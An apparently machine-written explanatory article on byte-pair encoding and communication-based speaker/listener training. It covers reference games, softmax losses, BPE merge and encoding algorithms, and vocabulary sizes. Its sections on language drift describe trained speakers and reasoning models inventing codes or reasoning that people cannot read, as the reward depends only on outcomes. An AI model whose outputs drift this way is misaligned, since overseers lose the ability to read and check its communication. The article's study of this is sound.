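# Byte-pair encoding in large language models and its consequences for communication-based training

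## Tokens, speakers and listeners

A large language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single byte. A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can choose from, and V is the length of that list. Most large language models have vocabularies of about 50,000 to 260,000 tokens, and most developers build them with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a longer one.

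Communication-based training teaches one model, the speaker, to write text that another model, the listener, has to act on. The listener's success is the speaker's training signal. This method can produce useful text without human-written examples. However, the speaker and listener can also succeed with text that no person can read, and a large BPE vocabulary gives them many ways to do so.

### How a language model chooses a token

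Given some text, a language model computes one number, a score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If z_k is the score of token k, then

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

Suppose a model has written "the red" and has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 4 for "circle", 2 for "square", 1 for "shape" and −2 for "banana". Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.002. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

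Softmax never returns exactly zero, so "banana" has some probability at every step, however small. The probabilities must also add up to one, so training cannot make one token more likely without making others less likely.

Developers first set the scores by pretraining on existing text. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the usual sequence for models that must also do something with language, which is to pretrain on a body of text that may be unrelated to the task and then adjust the same model to raise a task score. Human writing shapes everything the model learns in the first stage, but it need not influence what the model learns in the second.

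### The reference game

The simplest task for a speaker and a listener is a reference game. Both see the same few images, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker produces an utterance, and the listener must use it to identify the target.

Whether a description identifies the target depends on the other images shown with it. For example, the target might be a red circle shown with a red square and a blue circle. "The red shape" also fits the red square, so a listener relying only on the words has to guess between two images. "The red circle" fits only the target. If the other two images were a green square and a blue circle, "the red shape" would be enough.

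*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) uses a game of this kind and writes the listener as L(t|u), the probability that the target is image t given utterance u. The listener is a neural network that converts each image and the utterance into lists of numbers of equal length. It scores each image by multiplying the image's list by the utterance's list entry by entry and adding up the products. A softmax then turns the scores into L(t|u), using the same function that picks tokens but over three images instead of V tokens.

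The speaker is a second network, S(u|I, t), which generates an utterance u token by token from the images I and the target t. Its loss on one game is

−log L(t|u), where u is an utterance drawn from the speaker.

In the example, a listener that splits its probability evenly between the two red images gives the target a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If "the red circle" raises the target's probability to 0.98, the loss falls to 0.02. An utterance that leaves all three images equally likely has a loss of 1.10. Training adjusts the speaker's scores so that low-loss utterances become more probable.

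A token is either drawn or not, so adjusting the speaker takes some care. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, compared two ways of doing it. The first uses a smooth approximation to the random draw, which lets the training procedure calculate, through the listener's network, how a change in each word would have changed L(t|u). The second gives the speaker only a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. The speaker trained only on this reward did far worse, and on the harder of the two datasets it learned nothing.

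Communication-based training can use any task on which the listener's success can be scored, and reference games are only the simplest example. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had a speaker translate French into English and a listener translate that English into German. The speaker's reward was the log-probability that the listener assigned to the correct German sentence.

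### Why not simply train on captions?

An alternative is to train the speaker to reproduce descriptions written by people, using the cross-entropy loss of ordinary pretraining. The speaker then learns what people say about an image, but not which of the true things to say when a similar image is shown beside it.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured how much the speaker's choice of caption matters with people in both roles. The speaker had to send one of the existing captions of a target cartoon scene, and the listener chose between that scene and one other. When the two scenes were similar, listeners picked correctly 81% of the time if the speaker sent a random caption, and 97% if the speaker could see both scenes and choose the caption. Each condition had only 50 rounds, but the gap is what one would expect, because every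 caption was good English written for the target and a good part of the failures came from sending the wrong one.

White and colleagues found the same gap in neural speakers. They used two datasets. ShapeWorld contains computer-generated images of coloured shapes with computer-generated captions, and Colors contains people's descriptions of one patch of colour among three. A speaker trained to caption the target alone succeeded in 73% of ShapeWorld games and 67% of Colors games. Showing the captioning speaker all three images helped somewhat. When they trained this second design with the communication loss instead of the caption loss, it succeeded in 94% of Colors games, the best of any model they tried.

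That last figure comes from neural listeners other than the one the speaker had trained with. By this measure, several of the models outperformed descriptions written by people. Either the models really describe colours better than people do, or neural listeners respond to something other than what a person would.

The other argument for training through communication is the cost of human supervision. Wang and colleagues call human preferences an ideal but expensive source of supervision, and a learned listener can replace the human judge as often as training requires. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that general descriptions of images are plentiful, while examples of people using language for the particular task at hand often do not exist. In *Emergent Communication Fine-Tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models*, Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed applying the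 idea to large pretrained models, arguing that text alone gives them no practice in using language to achieve a goal.

### Where the objective comes from

The philosopher David Lewis set out signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how words could have meanings by convention when nobody ever met to agree on them. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the smallest version, in which the world is in one of two states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two signals to a receiver, who cannot see the state and must choose one of two acts. Both players gain if the act matches the state, and neither gains otherwise. They solve the problem by attaching a different signal to each state, and either pairing works equally well.

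Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that the sender follows a rule from states to signs and the receiver a rule from signs to acts, and once the rules fit together, neither party can gain by changing its own rule alone. The reverse code would have been just as stable. Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about each other, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or trial-and-error learning can also lead a pair to a working code, without that rationality or knowledge. A speaker and a listener that learn from reward are such a pair, and Lewis's theory does not favour English over any other code that works.

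A second root is the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. Grice held that people in conversation are usually cooperating, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists the more specific maxims he drew from this. They include the maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more so, and the maxim of quality, under which they should try to say what is true.

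Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned the idea of an informative speaker into a formula and tested it on people. In their model, a speaker chooses a word with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects in view that the word fits. If "blue" fits two objects and "circle" fits one, a speaker who wants to pick out the blue circle should say "circle" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2), or two thirds. They asked 206 participants to bet on which word a speaker would use, and the average bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the formula's predictions.

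*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews the more general version, the Rational Speech Act model. In this model, a speaker gains log P(w|u) from an utterance u, where w is the state of affairs the speaker has in mind and P is the belief of a listener who takes u literally. The higher an utterance's gain, the more likely the speaker is to choose it. Replacing w with the target image t and reversing the sign gives the loss −log L(t|u). Cognitive scientists had proposed the model as a description of how people talk, and White and colleagues used it to train a network. They did this for speed, because the original model weighs each utterance against every alternative, which is impractical when there are many, while a trained speaker produces its utterance directly.

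The loss captures only some of Grice's maxims. The term −log L(t|u) covers the requirement to be informative enough. White and colleagues add a penalty that grows with length, which covers the requirement to be no more informative than necessary. No term covers the maxim of quality. In the Rational Speech Act model, the literal listener enforces truth by ruling out any state of affairs in which the sentence would be false. A neural listener has no such rule, only scores learned from examples.

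### Language drift

Language drift is the movement of a trained speaker's text away from the words, grammar or meanings of natural language. Lee and colleagues showed that pretraining on human language does not prevent it. In their invented example, an unconstrained speaker has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and sends "floopy globber". The speaker and listener still win the game if the listener has learned what that phrase stands for.

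Lazaridou and colleagues separate the ways in which this can happen. In structural drift the text stops being fluent or grammatical. In semantic drift the words no longer fit the thing described, as when one of their speakers used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between what a person takes the message to mean and what the speaker and listener have come to use it for, and it can occur in flawless English. In one test they let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. It sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, so a person could only guess. The listener, which had trained alongside the speaker, picked correctly. The two had evidently settled on some further meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow, perhaps something about the brightness of the pixels. A check on grammar and truth would have passed this message. (Wang and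 colleagues use "semantic drift" more broadly, for any text that satisfies the listener while departing from the meanings and conventions of natural language.)

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give drift a mathematical definition. Let P be the distribution of what people would write in response to a prompt x, and let π be the model's distribution. The drift of π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to π, averaged over prompts:

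LD(π) = average over x of the sum, over all texts y, of P(y|x) · log [P(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The sum is large when the model gives very little probability to texts that people would write. For a speaker, x is the game and y is the utterance, and a speaker that always sends "floopy globber" gives almost no probability to "the red circle". Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nobody can compute P, so the definition is useful for proofs, but experiments need substitutes. For example, Lazaridou and colleagues use the probability that a separate language model, trained on ordinary text, gives to the speaker's message.

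Sullivan and Koller write about current reasoning models, whose training rewards correct final answers and puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning before them. Their mild example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English would be "Only owners can merge". Their extreme example is reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that no reader could follow. That training involves no listener, but it has the same gap, because the reward depends on the outcome and the text is only a means to it.

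In the reference game the gap is visible in the loss itself. The table extends the earlier example, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Utterance | Listener's probability for the red circle | Speaker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| the red shape | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the red circle | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| floopy globber | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Training on these numbers makes the speaker more likely to produce "floopy globber". The loss depends only on the listener's probability, so how well a person can read the utterance affects the loss only as far as the listener resembles a person.

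White and colleagues train their listener on real descriptions and then freeze it so that it cannot join the speaker in inventing a code, and their speakers did remain intelligible to other listeners trained on separate data. But this training does not determine how the listener responds to strings unlike those descriptions. Its softmax over images returns three probabilities that add up to one for any input, even "floopy globber", though no training example determined what the probabilities for such a string should be. A speaker limited to a handful of shape and colour words will seldom produce such strings, but a speaker with a BPE vocabulary can hardly avoid them at the start of training.

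## How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary and splits text

A BPE tokenizer is a program separate from the language model. One part runs once, on a sample of text, and produces an ordered list of merges. The other part uses that list to split any text into tokens. Developers finish the list before pretraining, and a speaker trained later still has to choose from the same tokens.

### From file compression to translation

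*A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, published in 1994 by the software engineer Philip Gage, described BPE as a way to make files smaller. A file is a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values. Gage's program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes and replaces every occurrence with a byte value that the data does not use. It repeats this until no pair is frequent enough or no unused value remains. It works on blocks of a few thousand bytes at a time, because a large file may leave no values unused. It stores a table of substitutions with each block so that another program can undo them.

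Gage's example is the string ABABCABCD. Writing X for AB gives XXCXCD, and writing Y for XC then gives XYYD. The second substitution replaces a pair that contains X, so a single symbol can come to represent a long string. A run of 1,024 identical bytes shrinks to one byte after ten substitutions, because each substitution doubles the length that a symbol covers.

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) applied the method to machine translation. Neural translation systems at the time had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not read or write any word outside it. This was a serious limit for languages like German, which forms new words by joining old ones, as in *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage*, a sewage water treatment plant. Sennrich and colleagues looked at 100 rare words in their German data and found that 56 were compounds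 and 21 were names. A system that could translate the parts could translate most such words without having seen them whole in training.

Gage needed the table only to restore the file, but Sennrich and colleagues applied it to new text. They merged characters instead of bytes and gave each merged unit a new number, so they no longer depended on unused byte values. This let them choose the number of merges, which is the only setting in their algorithm. They counted pairs only inside words, which made the program faster, and put a special symbol at the end of each word so that they could restore the spaces after translation.

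### Learning the merges

The training algorithm has five steps.

1. Count how often each word occurs in the training text. Write each word as a sequence of characters followed by the end-of-word symbol, shown here as "·".
2. Make a starting vocabulary of all the characters that occur, plus the end-of-word symbol.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring units. A pair inside a word that occurs five times counts five times.
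4. Join the most frequent pair into one new unit wherever it occurs. Add the new unit to the vocabulary and add the merge to the end of the list.
5. Go back to step 3, and stop after the chosen number of merges.

The code in Sennrich and colleagues' paper runs on a toy corpus in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The starting vocabulary is ten letters plus the end-of-word symbol, 11 units in total. The first count of adjacent pairs gives these totals.

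| Pair | Words that contain it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| e s, s t, t · | newest, widest | 9 each |
| w e | lower, newest | 8 |
| l o, o w | low, lower | 7 each |
| n e, e w | newest | 6 each |
| w · | low | 5 |
| w i, i d, d e | widest | 3 each |
| e r, r · | lower | 2 each |

Three pairs tie for the highest count, 9. The paper does not discuss ties, but its code uses Python's max function, which returns the first of several equal entries. In current versions of Python, that is the tied pair the program reached first when counting, so it joins "e s" into "es" and counts again. The count of "w e" drops from 8 to 2, because the e in "newest" is now part of "es". Ten merges follow in this order.

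| Order | Merge | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s → es | 9 |
| 2 | es + t → est | 9 |
| 3 | est + · → est· | 9 |
| 4 | l + o → lo | 7 |
| 5 | lo + w → low | 7 |
| 6 | n + e → ne | 6 |
| 7 | ne + w → new | 6 |
| 8 | new + est· → newest· | 6 |
| 9 | low + · → low· | 5 |
| 10 | w + i → wi | 3 |

Each merge shortens the text by one unit for every occurrence of the pair it replaces. The toy corpus shrinks from 95 units to 28, while the vocabulary grows from 11 entries to 21. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the general tradeoff as a much larger alphabet in return for a much shorter sequence. For English, it puts the starting alphabet at around a hundred symbols and the final vocabulary at around ten thousand or more.

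How ties are broken can change the result. If the program took the last of the tied pairs instead of the first, it would learn "t·", then "st·", then "est·". After three merges it would still have the ending "est·", but not "est" without the end-of-word symbol, so the word "tested" would split into seven units instead of five. Tie-breaking can also leave the text longer than necessary. *Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2024) gives a short string on which four merges can save only 10 units, depending on how ties are broken, while the best four merges save 11.

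*Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding* describes another method, which picks the four most frequent pairs at once and then chooses which occurrences to join. It shortens the same string by 12 symbols. BPE makes the best merge at each step and never undoes it, so it may not produce the shortest result.

Programs also differ in how they count pairs. The string "aaa" contains the pair "aa" twice, but a program can merge only one of these occurrences because they overlap. According to *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023), Sennrich and colleagues' code counts both, while SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer library, counts only one. Two BPE programs can therefore learn different merges from the same text.

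BPE never removes anything from the vocabulary. After the ten merges, the toy corpus contains only nine different units: "low·", "low", "e", "r", "·", "newest·", "wi", "d" and "est·". The other twelve entries, such as "es", "lo" and "new", were merged into longer units and no longer occur as separate units in the text. Real vocabularies contain such entries too. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which their program had merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred.

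### Encoding new text

The encoding algorithm uses only the list of merges and does no counting. It splits a word into its base units, finds the neighbouring pairs that appear in the list, and joins the pair that was learned earliest in training. It repeats this until no neighbouring pair is in the list, then replaces each unit with its number in the vocabulary.

The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy corpus. It starts as seven units, and the merges change it as follows.

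| Merge applied | Result |
|---|---|
| none | l o w e s t · |
| 1 | l o w es t · |
| 2 | l o w est · |
| 3 | l o w est· |
| 4 | lo w est· |
| 5 | low est· |

None of the remaining merges applies, so "lowest" becomes the two tokens "low" and "est·". The split happens to match the word's grammar, because "low" and "est" are frequent in this corpus. "Lower" was in the corpus but becomes four tokens ("low", "e", "r" and "·"), because two occurrences were too few for the program to learn "er".

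The encoder always splits the same word in the same way. Other sequences of tokens can spell the same word, such as "lo", "w" and "est·" for "lowest", and a model can generate those sequences too.

### Bytes as base units

A vocabulary that starts from the characters in the training text has no token for any other character. Starting from every possible character would be impractical because the Unicode standard, which assigns a number to each character of the world's writing systems, contains about 150,000 characters and continues to change (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*).

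OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) solved this by going back to bytes. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, represents each character as one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte, a Korean or Japanese character usually takes three, and most emoji take four. GPT-2's tokenizer starts with one token for each of the 256 byte values and learns 50,000 merges on top of them. One more token, added by hand, brings V to 50,257.

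Byte-pair encoding can represent any string, because all text is a sequence of bytes and every byte has a token. In the worst case, no merges apply and the encoder returns one token per byte. A vocabulary of only the 256 single-byte tokens could also represent any string, but the sequences would be very long. Karpathy and Turgutlu explain that a model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, 1,024 in GPT-2, so with such long sequences that limit would cover little text.

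The guarantee holds only if the vocabulary contains every byte that text can use. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, checked the tokenizers of many openly available models and found that StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has no token for one of the bytes that UTF-8 allows. Its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

Some sequences of tokens are not text. The Japanese character お consists of three bytes, and GPT-2 has a token for the first two, which does not correspond to any character by itself. Land and Bartolo warn that such fragments can make a model's output impossible to decode. A speaker that has not yet learned which tokens belong together can therefore send tokens that do not form a string of characters.

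### Chunks and special tokens

Before merging, both algorithms cut the text into chunks, roughly one per word, and no merge may join units from different chunks. The usual rule is to cut at spaces, which stops common sequences of words from becoming single tokens (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025, *SuperBPE*). Chunking also saves memory during training, because the program can store each distinct word once with its count.

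GPT-2's rule separates letters, digits and punctuation. It also attaches a space to the chunk that follows, so "low" at the start of a text and " low" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens. The space replaces the end-of-word symbol. Later tokenizers changed the rule. GPT-4's tokenizer allows a single punctuation mark to begin a chunk of letters, and Land and Bartolo found that this produced tokens such as "$PostalCodesNL".

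Developers add special tokens by hand rather than through merging. These tokens mark, for example, the end of a document or the start of a user's message, and the tokenizer recognises them before chunking the text. GPT-2 has one special token, but newer models often reserve many for later use. Land and Bartolo counted 1,542 untrained special tokens in AI21's Jamba model.

### How real text splits

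Common English words usually become one token each. In GPT-2, " the" and " is" are single tokens, while "Tokenization" becomes "Token" and "ization". Numbers are split less consistently. Karpathy and Turgutlu show that 127 is one token in GPT-2 and 677 is two, because the split depends only on which digit sequences were frequent in the tokenizer's training text.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) compares the tokenizers of several generations of its models. In the table, "␣" stands for a space and "/" separates tokens. The Japanese phrase means "happy birthday".

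| Text | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| antidisestablishmentarianism | ant / idis / establishment / arian / ism | ant / idis / establish / ment / arian / ism | ant / idis / est / ablishment / arian / ism |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 / ␣+ / ␣2 / ␣= / ␣4 | 2 / ␣+ / ␣ / 2 / ␣= / ␣ / 4 | same as GPT-4 |
| お誕生日おめでとう | 14 tokens | 9 tokens | 8 tokens |

GPT-4o's vocabulary is about four times the size of GPT-2's, yet GPT-4o needs one more token to encode the long English word. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens on average but not in every case, since a new merge can use up letters that an older merge needed. The splits also need not follow a word's structure, as with "est" and "ablishment".

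The Japanese phrase has nine characters, but GPT-2 uses 14 tokens for it because it cuts five of the characters into two pieces each. GPT-4o still cuts one of those five, but it has single tokens for two pairs of characters. One of these pairs, 生日, is the Chinese word for birthday, and the Japanese word is 誕生日. The tokenizer splits the Japanese word before 生日, probably because the Chinese word was common in its training text.

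Such differences also affect whole languages. Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, measured tokens per character in eight languages. Most of the OpenAI tokenizers they tested produced several times more tokens for Hindi, Japanese and Chinese than a tokenizer built for over 100 languages. The newest, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, produced counts much closer to that tokenizer's. OpenAI has not confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses, but Willison (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts, which suggests that the splits have not changed.

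### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, which Google's BERT model made well known, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs. In the usual description, it scores each pair by dividing the pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts, which favours units that rarely occur apart. In the toy corpus, "e s" occurs 9 times, but e occurs 17 times and s 9 times, so the score is 9 / (17 × 9), or about 0.06. The pair "i d" occurs only 3 times, but neither letter occurs anywhere else, so its score is 3 / (3 × 3), or about 0.33, and WordPiece would merge it first. When encoding, WordPiece ignores the order of the merges. It takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. With the toy vocabulary, BPE splits "nest" into "n" and "est·", because it learned "es" before "ne". Longest-match encoding starts with "ne" and produces four tokens,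 "ne", "s", "t" and "·".

Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a large vocabulary and removing tokens. *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (Land and Pinter, 2025) describes how it gives each token a probability and scores a split by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If "low" has probability 0.02, "est" 0.01, "lo" 0.01 and "west" 0.005, then splitting "lowest" into "low" + "est" scores 0.0002 and splitting it into "lo" + "west" scores 0.00005, so the encoder chooses the first. Training begins with a set of frequent strings, ten times the target size in Land and Pinter's version. The program estimates the token probabilities from all possible splits of the training text, removes the tokens that lower the text's probability least when removed, and repeats both steps until it reaches the target size.

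Unigram's splits often follow the parts of English words more closely than BPE's do. Land and Pinter found that Unigram splits "attached" into "attach" and "ed", where BPE gives "att" and "ached". With vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, Unigram found 61% of the true boundaries between word parts and BPE found 19%. But BPE correctly split "intended" into "intend" and "ed" where Unigram did not, and both methods wrongly cut "weapons" into "we", "ap" and "ons". The two methods needed almost the same number of tokens for the same text.

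### Merging across words: SuperBPE

The chunking rule limits how much BPE can shorten a text. Even if every word were a single token, tokens would average only 4.68 bytes in Liu and colleagues' English data. Ordinary BPE with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens already averages 4.45 bytes per token, so further merges gain little.

SuperBPE removes the limit partway through training. It runs ordinary BPE up to a chosen vocabulary size, the transition point, then continues from the same vocabulary but ignores the chunk boundaries at spaces, so it can learn tokens such as " by the way" and " on the other hand". With the same vocabulary size of 200,000 tokens, it reaches up to 6.63 bytes per token. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

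Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the space rule from the beginning, which shortened the text less than dropping it later. Without the rule, BPE learns many tokens made of the end of one word and the start of the next. Because it never undoes a merge, these tokens make it harder to form tokens for whole phrases later. Delaying the change lets BPE build words first and then join them. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, trained both kinds of tokenizer on the same English text and found that they match up to the transition point, as the method implies.

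### Tokens that the merge order never reaches

The encoder can always produce a token learned in training, provided the chunking rule stays the same, because it repeats the merges in the order that created the token. It may never produce a token that a developer adds by hand. Suppose a developer wants "lowest·" to be a single token in the toy vocabulary and adds a merge that joins "lowe" and "st·". The encoder applies merge 1 first, which joins "e" and "s", and after merge 3 the word ends in "est·". The units "lowe" and "st·" never appear next to each other, so the new merge never applies. Joining "low" and "est·" would work, because the existing merges leave those two units.

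*Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) calls this the merge ordering problem and gives a real example. A Ukrainian tokenizer builds the token "країн" (the stem of the word for "country") from "краї" and "н". The tokenizers of two openly available models, NVIDIA's Nemotron and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, join "ї" and "н" earlier, which leaves "кра" and "їн". If a developer copies the Ukrainian merge into either tokenizer, the new token is in the vocabulary but the tokenizer never produces it.

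Didenko solves this by running the existing merges on each new token, then adding merges that join the remaining pieces. This made all 28,134 tokens inserted into Nemotron's tokenizer and all 45,398 inserted into GPT-OSS's reachable. Ukrainian text then needed about a third fewer tokens. The new tokens replaced existing ones, and text in three other Cyrillic-script languages needed 7% to 10% more. Didenko did not train a model with either tokenizer, so the effect on a model's writing is unknown.

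The chunking rule, like merge order, can make a token unreachable. If the rule cuts a string in two, no merge can rejoin the pieces, and Land and Bartolo found that the Gemma and Yi models had tokens for HTML tags that were unreachable for this reason. They test a token by turning it into text, encoding that text again and checking whether the same token comes back. In Command R, a Cohere model, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that developers had added by hand failed the test, and the model's weights showed that none of them had received any real training. Such a token never appears in the model's training text, but it is still in the vocabulary, so the model can sample it when generating text.

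## Why byte-pair encoding is the default for large language models

BPE became the default because it can represent any text, it shortens the sequences that a model has to process, fast software exists for it, and influential models used it. Other tokenizers can also represent any text and shorten sequences, so BPE's software and its use in influential models explain much of why developers choose it over the alternatives.

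### Coverage and shorter sequences

A tokenizer that lacks a character limits every model built on it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's T5, whose tokenizer cannot represent curly braces, so the model handles many programming languages badly. Byte-level BPE avoids this by falling back on single bytes, but a Unigram tokenizer with the same fallback also covers any text, as does Google's ByT5, which has only 259 tokens (the 256 bytes and three special tokens).

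Merging bytes into longer tokens saves computation because a language model runs all its layers once per token. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token when they applied Llama 3's tokenizer to English web text. At that rate, a document of 10,000 bytes becomes about 2,100 tokens, and the layers run about a fifth as often. The saving is larger in attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons falls from about 50 million for 10,000 bytes to about 2.2 million for 2,100 tokens.

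A model can therefore be trained on more text with the same compute. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models on about 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the model that used single bytes and 471 gigabytes for the one that used Gemma 2's tokenizer.

BPE also tends to encode text in fewer tokens than Unigram does. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) reports that Unigram produced 18.5% more tokens than BPE on English text and 39.6% more on a mixture of five languages. The direction in which a method builds its vocabulary seems to matter more than what it optimises. A method that merges upwards like BPE but chooses its merges by likelihood produced only 0.5% more tokens than BPE on English, while one that works downwards like Unigram but aims for compression produced 7.4% more. Land and Pinter found almost equal token counts for BPE and Unigram, but they used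 much smaller vocabularies and their own version of Unigram training, so the gap depends on the set-up.

### Software and history

According to Gigant and colleagues, the most popular frameworks for training language models offer BPE as the default because it has highly optimised implementations, such as OpenAI's tiktoken and Hugging Face's tokenizers library. They describe Unigram as harder and more resource-intensive to implement. They also attribute BPE's default status to the influence of GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral, which other developers copied.

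Some developers copied the tokenizer itself. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged, and the Pythia and MPT-7B-8k models use the one from GPT-NeoX-20B. Meister (2026) writes in *TokEval* that developers usually choose a tokenizer by a few rules of thumb, such as its vocabulary size or how much it shortens text, and rarely revisit the choice. Testing an alternative properly requires training another model. Changing the tokenizer after pretraining is also difficult, because the model has learned a separate list of numbers for each token in the old vocabulary.

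### How large a vocabulary should be

The number of merges sets the vocabulary size, and developers have chosen larger and larger numbers.

| Model | Year | Vocabulary size (V) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 50,257 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 128,256 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2024 | 131,072 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200,000 |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | about 262,000 |

Much of this growth reflects a wider range of languages. Google went from 32,000 tokens in T5 to 256,000 in its multilingual successor, mT5, by 2021. There is less evidence for late 2026. GPT-6 probably still has GPT-4o's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, judging by the token counts that Willison reported. The tokenizers trained for the TokEval experiments, which Meister ran as part of developing the open Swiss model Apertus 2, had about 128,000 tokens.

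A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens but makes the output layer larger. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) describes models that represent each token as a list of 1,536 numbers. To score the possible next tokens, such a model multiplies its final list by a table with one row per token. With 128,256 tokens, the table has 197 million entries, and the model uses all of them at every step. With GPT-2's vocabulary it would have 77 million, and with Gemma 3's about 403 million. The input table is just as large but takes little computation to use, since the model looks up only one row at a time. These models also have a third table of the same size, and the three tables hold 591 million of each model's 1.27 billion parameters.

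A vocabulary that takes up half of a small model's parameters can take up a much smaller share of a large one's. Doubling the length of the vectors that represent tokens doubles the size of the output table, but it makes the matrices in the model's other layers about four times as large.

A larger vocabulary also contains more rare tokens, which the model has fewer chances to learn. *Objective vs. Search* reports that only 204 different BPE tokens made up half of an English test text. For a 128,000-token vocabulary shared by five languages, the figure was 1,483.

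Adding tokens for a language can even worsen a model's predictions in that language. Meister and colleagues built a tokenizer from a sample in which Tamil had the largest share, although Tamil made up only about 0.1% of the language model's training text. The model predicted Tamil less well than a model with an ordinary tokenizer, and the drop was larger for Tamil than for any of the other 30 languages. The researchers suspect that the training text contained too little Tamil for the model to learn the added tokens.

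Whether a string is a single token also affects how likely a model is to write it. Lesci and colleagues (2025, cited by Meister) estimated that a model can give a string up to 17 times more probability when it is one token rather than two.

### Bits per byte

Loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenizers, because they split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The usual alternative is bits per byte, where lower is better. It is the sum of −log₂ p over all tokens in the text, divided by the text's length in bytes, where p is the probability the model gave each token. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of "the red circle" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, they contribute 2, 3 and 1 bits. The phrase has 14 bytes, so the result is 6/14, or 0.43, bits per byte.

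Many researchers have treated this measure as neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested that belief on untrained models, which give every token the same probability, 1/V. Each token then costs log₂ V bits, so

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte and raises the number of bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. An untrained model that reads single bytes scores exactly 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with Llama 3's tokenizer needs about 17 bits for each token, and with 4.75 bytes per token it scores about 3.6 bits per byte. Its score is lower because the tokenizer was fitted to real text. Frequent strings became single tokens, so even before training the model gives frequent text a higher probability than random bytes.

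Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models with BPE tokenizers scored lowest on English web text at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, on Hindi at 504, and on Russian at 117,000. On Chinese, the score was still falling at about a million.

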